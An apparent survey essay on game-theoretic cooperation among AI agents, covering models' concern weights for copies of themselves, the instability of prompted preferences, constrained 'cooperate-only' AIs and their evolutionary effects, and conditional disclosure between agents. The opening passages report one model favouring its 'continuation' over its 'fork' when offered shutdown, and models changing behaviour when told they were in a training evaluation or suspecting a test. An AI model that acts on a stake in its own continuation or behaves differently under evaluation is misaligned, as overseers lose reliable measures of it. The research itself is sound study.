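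GPT-5.6 Sol had a concern weight of about 1 for a copy of itself and for a different model with similar goals, and a lower weight for most other partners. In public, it gave away more credits and more of its preferred tasks. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every partner's credits as much as its own, usually accepted worse tasks to improve its partner's, and hardly changed its behaviour in public. By this measure, its generosity came mostly from concern for its partners. A player with a concern weight of α = 1 is also easy to exploit.

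These weights changed easily when the prompt changed. The prompt called one partner the model's "continuation" and another its "fork", but otherwise described both in the same words, as having the same model weights and the same context. GPT-5.6 Sol was usually willing to be shut down so that its continuation would get 10,000 credits, but was almost never willing to do this for its fork. In a third condition, the prompt said that the game was a training evaluation that rewarded each model for its own credits. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 then became much less generous, while Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour copies of itself over other models.

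Perrault and Wilder conclude that current models don't have very "sticky" dispositions, and that results from one setting may not predict behaviour in another. Their setting was also plainly artificial. In 19% of the baseline responses they checked, GLM 5.3 mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation, and models don't always mention such suspicions.

### A role or a preference?

The main objection to treating these models as types is that a role in a prompt is only an instruction. Harsanyi's players keep their type throughout the game, and a concern weight is useful because the same number predicts choices under different payoffs. A model may stop following its instruction partway through a game, or give the other player's payoff a different weight when the payoffs change.

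Tests of social value orientation give the objection some support. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models mostly score as prosocial but expresses doubt that their values are stable across situations. Saponara and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options changed several models' scores. GPT-5.4 scored as selfish when it chose for itself and as prosocial when it predicted a participant's choice. A model's score also did not predict how it would play the centipede games without an assigned orientation. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models strongly preferred fairness when dividing money, but that the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, also had a significant effect.

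Multiplying all payoffs by the same number is a more direct test, because it leaves every threshold for α unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) collected 20,000 model decisions across ten payoff scales. Cooperation changed with the scale in all five models, but the direction of the trend differed between them. The size of the effect also depended on the language of the prompt, though the wording of the translations may explain part of this.

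The best evidence for stable preferences comes from using choices in one game to predict choices in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave language models 24 roles and had them play three games about shared costs and resources. They estimated how much each model cared about its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, while allowing for short-sightedness, random errors and a habit of repeating earlier moves. The estimates broadly matched the assigned roles. A behavioural model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, while preferences measured with 15 standard tests didn't consistently help. But the role was in the prompt in every game, so the experiment shows only that behaviour is fairly consistent while the instruction stays the same.

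Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of generosity inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Given 100 units of money to divide, the model gave away on average 49% when told to be generous, 22% when told to be selfish and 46% with no role. The researchers found internal features whose activity differed between the two roles, then adjusted those features without assigning a role. In a trust game, the model invested 16% of its money without adjustment, 43% when the features were adjusted in the generous direction and 3% when they were adjusted in the opposite direction. The same adjustment hardly affected its answers to reasoning puzzles.

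The two roles seem to draw on something that also governs choices in other games, at least in this model. It looks more like a preference for equal shares than a concern weight, because the "generous" adjustment made the model both offer more in the ultimatum game and demand more before accepting an offer. A responder that cared more about its partner's payoff would accept lower offers, since refusing leaves both players with nothing.

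If an agent's type lasts only as long as its prompt, its behavior is harder for a partner to predict. The partner has observed a model under a particular set of instructions, and the agent's owner can change those instructions between meetings without changing the agent's name. A long record of cooperation is then weak evidence about the next round unless the partner has some assurance that the instructions haven't changed.

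## Choosing an AI that can only cooperate

A partner would have that assurance if it could see that the agent had a constraint its owner couldn't remove. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, ask who would choose an agent with such a constraint. In their model, people play a single prisoner's dilemma through AIs. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get a bonus b from mutual cooperation, with R + b > T. Everyone knows the share x of conditional cooperators, but nobody can see another person's type.

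Each player first chooses one of two AIs, at no cost. The constrained AI, which Ao and Wu call "moral", can only cooperate. The free AI can cooperate or defect, as its user prefers. The players then see each other's choice of AI and move at the same time. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A conditional cooperator values mutual cooperation at 6, which is the payoff of 3 plus a bonus of 3.

### Two thresholds

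Without the constrained AI, a conditional cooperator who expects cooperation with probability q cooperates if

(R + b)q + S(1 − q) ≥ Tq + P(1 − q)

which means q ≥ κ, where

κ = (P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S)

Only conditional cooperators cooperate, so x must be at least κ, which is 1/2 in the example. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when x meets this condition.

Now suppose that x is below κ, so everyone with a free AI defects, and one conditional cooperator chooses the constrained AI. Other conditional cooperators see that she will cooperate, so they cooperate too, because they value that at 6 and exploiting her at 5. Selfish partners exploit her. She gains by giving up the option to defect if

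x(R + b) + (1 − x)S > P

which means x > (P − S)/(R + b − S), or 1/6 in the example. Between 1/6 and 1/2, the constrained AI therefore makes some cooperation possible where there would otherwise be none.

*Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation* (Holdahl and Wu, 2023) finds the same threshold for a conditional cooperator who moves first in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Visible commitment works like moving first, because the partner knows before choosing that it will get cooperation.

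A selfish first mover in the sequential game cooperates if x is at least 1/3, but selfish people never choose the constrained AI in equilibrium. A person choosing an AI can leave it to others to commit, which a first mover cannot do. A selfish person whose partner has the constrained AI earns 5 with the free AI and 3 with the constrained one, while a conditional cooperator would cooperate either way. The constrained AI is therefore always more attractive to conditional cooperators than to selfish people.

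Experiments give some support to the idea that delegation works as commitment. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), delegating to autonomous agents raised cooperation in public goods experiments, apparently because people couldn't adjust to what others did. But an AI without a constraint may have the opposite effect. Ao and Wu cite an experiment by Köbis and colleagues (2025), in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal instead of specific instructions.

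### Who adopts the constrained AI, and who gains

If a third of people are conditional cooperators, only some of them choose the constrained AI in equilibrium. If they all chose it, anyone with an unconstrained AI would be selfish, and the constraint would only expose its users to exploitation. If none of them chose it, any one of them would gain by switching to it.

A conditional cooperator's choice of AI makes no difference when her partner has the constrained AI, since both cooperate in any case. When her partner is a conditional cooperator with a free AI, the constraint turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation, a gain of 5. When her partner is selfish, it costs her 1. If a share m of conditional cooperators adopt it, she is indifferent when

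5 × (1/3)(1 − m) = 1 × (2/3)

which gives m = 0.6. The general formula is

m = 1 − (1 − x)(P − S)/[x(R + b − P)]

Choosing the free AI is now evidence about its user, because only one in six people with a free AI is a conditional cooperator, compared with one in three in the whole population. Two conditional cooperators who both kept the free AI therefore defect against each other.

The table gives the payoffs without the bonus. One person in five has the constrained AI, because 60% of a third of the population adopted it.

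| | Partner has the constrained AI (20%) | Partner is a conditional cooperator with a free AI (13%) | Partner is selfish (67%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator, constrained AI | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Conditional cooperator, free AI | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Selfish person, free AI | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 |

Conditional cooperators earn 1.16 on average and selfish people 1.80. Without the constrained AI, everyone would defect and earn 1. Both groups are therefore better off, but selfish people receive about nine tenths of the total gain. In 27% of pairs, a selfish person exploits someone with the constrained AI, while only 9% reach mutual cooperation.

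The people who adopt the constrained AI earn no more than they would have without it. They choose it because they value mutual cooperation for its own sake. Counting the bonus, either AI is worth 2 to them, compared with 1 if everyone defected.

### Why adoption dies out

Ao and Wu then let the mix of types change, using the *indirect evolutionary approach*. People act on their preferences, but preferences spread when their holders earn more. The bonus affects what conditional cooperators choose, but it doesn't count as earnings.

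Ao and Wu's result holds for any continuous process in which the type that earns more becomes more common. The next table illustrates the result using the rule in Holdahl and Wu's model, under which each type grows in proportion to its average payoff.

| Generation | Share of conditional cooperators | Of these, share with the constrained AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
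|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 60% | 1.16 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 24% | 38% | 1.01 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 19% | 16% | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 17% | 4% | 0.99 | 1.03 |

As conditional cooperators become rarer, fewer of them find it worthwhile to commit. Once their share falls below about 23%, they earn less than they would if nobody could commit. Their share settles at 1/6, where adoption falls to zero, everyone defects, and both types earn 1.

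With the constrained AI, people in this population cooperate for a while, but the share of conditional cooperators falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Without it, they would have defected from the start, and the share would have stayed at 1/3. If a later change made cooperation possible at a share of 1/4, for example, the population that had used the constrained AI would have too few conditional cooperators left to benefit.

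If conditional cooperators begin as a majority, their share can fall even when everyone has a free AI, because selfish people still exploit them. But the decline stops once their share drops below 1/2, because they then find cooperating too risky and stop. With the constrained AI, they keep cooperating, and their share keeps falling until it reaches 1/6.

Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition may favour AIs without moral constraints, because they can behave well or badly, whichever is more advantageous. Ao and Wu's model also ends without constrained AIs, but for a different reason. The constraint is useful to the people who choose it, and it disappears because its use makes those people rarer.

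### Hidden preferences and evolution

The result fits a wider theory of how preferences evolve. As Ao and Wu recount, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) and others found that when people meet at random and can't see each other's preferences, selection weakly favours those who maximise their own material payoffs. Someone with other preferences sometimes gives up earnings and can't direct the benefit towards people like herself.

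The outcome changes when preferences are visible. In Holdahl and Wu's sequential game, players who know each other's types cooperate whenever the second mover is a conditional cooperator. With the payoffs used here and a population that is one-third conditional cooperators, conditional cooperators earn 2.33 on average and selfish people earn 1.33, so conditional cooperators take over. The constrained AI shows partners that its user will cooperate, but it doesn't show her which partners will exploit her, and she couldn't respond if it did because the AI can only cooperate.

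How well people can see each other's preferences may itself evolve. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) models the abilities to detect others' preferences and feign one's own as evolving together with the preferences. Ao and Wu rule out feigning, because a selfish person can look committed only by accepting the constraint.

The long-run prediction assumes that higher earnings make a preference more common. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* cites work by Frenkel, Heller and Teper in which several biases survive without being visible, because each roughly offsets the errors that the others cause. In the processes used in that work, the higher-earning type doesn't always spread. The long-run prediction also assumes that the constrained AI stays in use while preferences change. Preferences probably change much more slowly than AI products do, so developers might replace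 that AI long before the erosion had gone far. The prediction that selfish people gain most in the short run doesn't depend on either assumption.

Holdahl and Wu propose protecting conditional cooperators by charging for entry to a zone where they meet only each other. In their sequential game, a selfish person who got in would earn 4 on average (3 when moving first and 5 when moving second), compared with 1 outside. A fee above 3 therefore keeps selfish people out, while conditional cooperators would pay up to 5 because they also value the bonus. But a conditional cooperator who earns 3 and pays 3 has nothing left, so her type would still decline. If the institution returns the fees to everyone equally, her descendants need a discount of more than a third to keep up with selfish people. Holdahl and Wu find that conditional cooperators can prevail if both the bonus and the discount are large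 enough.

### Constraints that are hard to see or sometimes fail

In practice, a person may not know which AI a partner is using. The Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to publish a card with its provider, version and capabilities. Ao and Wu point out that the card doesn't certify what the agent is unable to do.

Suppose each player sees the other's choice of AI with probability ρ. A conditional cooperator with a free AI then cooperates with a committed partner only if she sees the commitment. The first person to adopt the constrained AI gains if ρx(R + b − S) > P − S, so the adoption threshold in the example rises from 1/6 to 1/(6ρ). Poor visibility therefore preserves cooperative preferences, because conditional cooperators act on them less often and adopters gain less. The share of conditional cooperators stops falling at 21% if ρ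 is 0.8 and at 33% if ρ is 0.5. With ρ at 0.5, a population that starts at 33% never adopts the constrained AI and keeps all its conditional cooperators.

In this example, the formula applies only when ρ is above 1/3. For lower values, Ao and Wu don't work out all the equilibria, but they prove that selfish people never earn less than conditional cooperators.

A constraint that occasionally fails has the opposite effect. Suppose that with probability ε the constrained AI leaves its user free to choose, and her partner can't tell when this happens. If ε is small, conditional cooperators still cooperate with anyone who has the constrained AI. When the constraint fails against a partner with a free AI, its user defects, because that partner is probably selfish. If the partner is a conditional cooperator after all, she gets 5. This makes the constrained AI slightly more attractive, and the threshold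 becomes

(1 − ε)(P − S) / [(1 − ε)(R + b − S) + ε(T − P)]

With a failure rate of 10%, the threshold falls from 16.7% to 15.5%, so people keep adopting the constrained AI at lower shares of conditional cooperators and the erosion goes further. In this example, the result holds for failure rates below 1/3. A higher rate could make the constrained AI attractive to selfish people too.

### A right to refuse

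Users of the constrained AI lose out partly because they have to play with whomever they meet. Suppose either player can refuse to play after seeing the partner's AI, in which case both get an amount o between S and R.

There is now an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, chooses the constrained AI and refuses to play with anyone who has a free one. Both types earn 3, so conditional cooperators don't decline. A selfish person who switched to the free AI would find no partners and get only o. The equilibrium depends on people believing that anyone who chooses the free AI is selfish.

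But refusal doesn't always protect conditional cooperators. Suppose that o is 0.5 and 10% of people are conditional cooperators. In another equilibrium, they all choose the constrained AI and refuse partners with free AIs, while selfish people keep the free AI and play with each other. Conditional cooperators earn

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75

and selfish people earn 0.95, because getting 1 from mutual defection is better than being refused. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls even though it is already below 1/6, where nobody would adopt the constrained AI without a right to refuse. When x is above 1/6 and o is below 1, the original equilibrium also survives, with everyone accepting every partner.

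Ao and Wu prove that an equilibrium without a disadvantage exists at every mix of types, but their theory doesn't predict which equilibrium people will reach. Since that no-disadvantage equilibrium requires selfish people to also choose AIs that can only cooperate, a platform that admitted only such AIs might be an easier way to reach it than waiting for individuals to start refusing partners.

### Always cooperating or discriminating

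An AI that always cooperates may have a different effect when it is a player in its own right. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models people who play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each other and with AIs. "Samaritan" AIs cooperate with everyone. "Discriminatory" AIs recognise whether a person is about to cooperate or defect, and do the same.

People in this model copy other players' behaviour. They are more likely to copy someone who earns more, and the intensity of selection, β, measures how much earnings matter. Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 2. Samaritans treat cooperators and defectors alike, so defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. They can increase cooperation only if people sometimes copy their example despite its lower earnings. Discriminatory AIs make cooperating earn more than defecting if they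 are more than half of all players, but they give people no example to copy, because they do whatever the person they meet does.

Booker and colleagues' equations for very large populations give the following long-run rates of cooperation among people, if some people cooperate at the start:

| Share of AIs among all players | β | With Samaritan AIs | With Discriminatory AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
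| 20% | 1 | 15% | 0% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 1 | 87% | 100% |
| 60% | 5 | 1% | 100% |

Samaritan AIs promote cooperation well when people pay little attention to earnings. Discriminatory AIs do so better when people pay close attention, as long as there are enough of these AIs. The share of Samaritans needed for full cooperation in this game is 1 − e^(−β), which is 10% when β is 0.1 and 63% when it is 1. This comes from Booker and colleagues' full formula, because their simplified one contains a mistake. The published version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma through Discriminatory and Samaritan AIs* (2024), adds that people cooperate more if they can recognise AIs and disregard the AIs' earnings.

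Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, make a similar comparison in the ultimatum game. Proposers offer either 50% or 10% of a sum, and receivers either insist on 50% or accept anything. In populations with 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, AI proposers that always offered half had no effect under the strongest selection tested, while about 58 AI receivers that insisted on half were enough to make people fair. Because a proposer that offers everyone half gives receivers no reason to insist on it, Song and colleagues also tried AI proposers that offer half only to receivers who would refuse less. These worked better than either kind of unconditional AI, and fewer were needed.

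These models leave out the loss that drives Ao and Wu's result, which falls on the person who chose the AI. When a person exploits a Samaritan in these models, the AI bears the loss, and the number of AIs stays fixed however badly they do. These models also assume that Discriminatory AIs predict people perfectly, which is a strong assumption when preferences are hidden.

An AI can decide whom to cooperate with by responding to the other player's constraint instead of judging their character, as the mediators that Tewolde and colleagues tested do. If it cooperates only with partners whose AI has the same rule, even a selfish person loses nothing by adopting it. Tewolde and colleagues also class players that always cooperate as "second-order free riders", because they leave the burden of punishing defectors to others.

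### Revealing a type on condition

Such a rule is enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection for both types. But agents have to learn each other's private information when the best joint outcome depends on it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can reveal such information only if the other agent has made a matching commitment.

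Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. Only country 2 knows whether it is strong or weak. A strong country 2 accepts no less than 0.7, and a weak one accepts no less than 0.3. If country 1 thinks its opponent is strong with probability below 2/3, its best offer is 0.3, which a strong opponent refuses, so they fight.

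Country 2 could let inspectors verify its strength, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could then attack. A strong country 2 therefore prefers war to inspection. Unconditional disclosure doesn't help, even though it is truthful and does not directly lower country 2's payoff.

With conditional disclosure, country 2 allows inspection only if country 1 has made a binding commitment not to attack the weak point and to offer a strong opponent, for example, 0.8. A strong country 2 then gets 0.8 instead of the 0.7 it would get from war, and country 1 gets 0.2 instead of 0.1. If country 1 refuses to commit, it learns nothing.

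Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a general result of this kind. Each agent submits a device that determines what it will do and whom it will tell its type, depending on the other agents' devices. If all the devices match, the agents reveal their types and carry out the agreed plan. If one agent submits a different device, the others share their types only among themselves and keep that agent's payoff as low as they can. An equilibrium can support any feasible plan, including any efficient one, that gives every type of agent at least as much as it could get under that punishment.

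A device that requires an exact match can't cooperate with a differently written device that would behave the same way. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that runs the other agent's program to see how it would respond. If each program always ran the other, neither would ever finish, so each has a small chance of disclosing and cooperating without checking. A shared random signal makes copies of the program do this at the same moment. Because the program sometimes doesn't check, another agent can exploit it slightly. If the chance of not checking is 1%, an agent can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game by deviating.

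To use such a program, an agent must prove that the code it shows is the code it runs. Showing the code may also reveal the private information the agent wanted to protect. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other and report only what their devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

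*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for an inventor who must reveal an idea to sell it. AI agents for the inventor and an investor negotiate inside secure hardware. If they agree, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes the session. Suppose the idea is worth 0.8 with investment and 0.4 to the inventor alone. Without the hardware, the investor could take the idea without paying, so the inventor reveals nothing. With it, the agents split the gain equally, so the inventor gets 0.6 and the investor 0.2.

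This protects an idea only if it is worth less than what hardware providers would risk by colluding to steal it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that such agreements still face problems with compliance and leaks. An agent that wants to prove it is prosocial faces a further difficulty, because its concern for others and its commitments may be spread across the weights of a neural network rather than written in any line of code. Di Giovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could read each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated beforehand.
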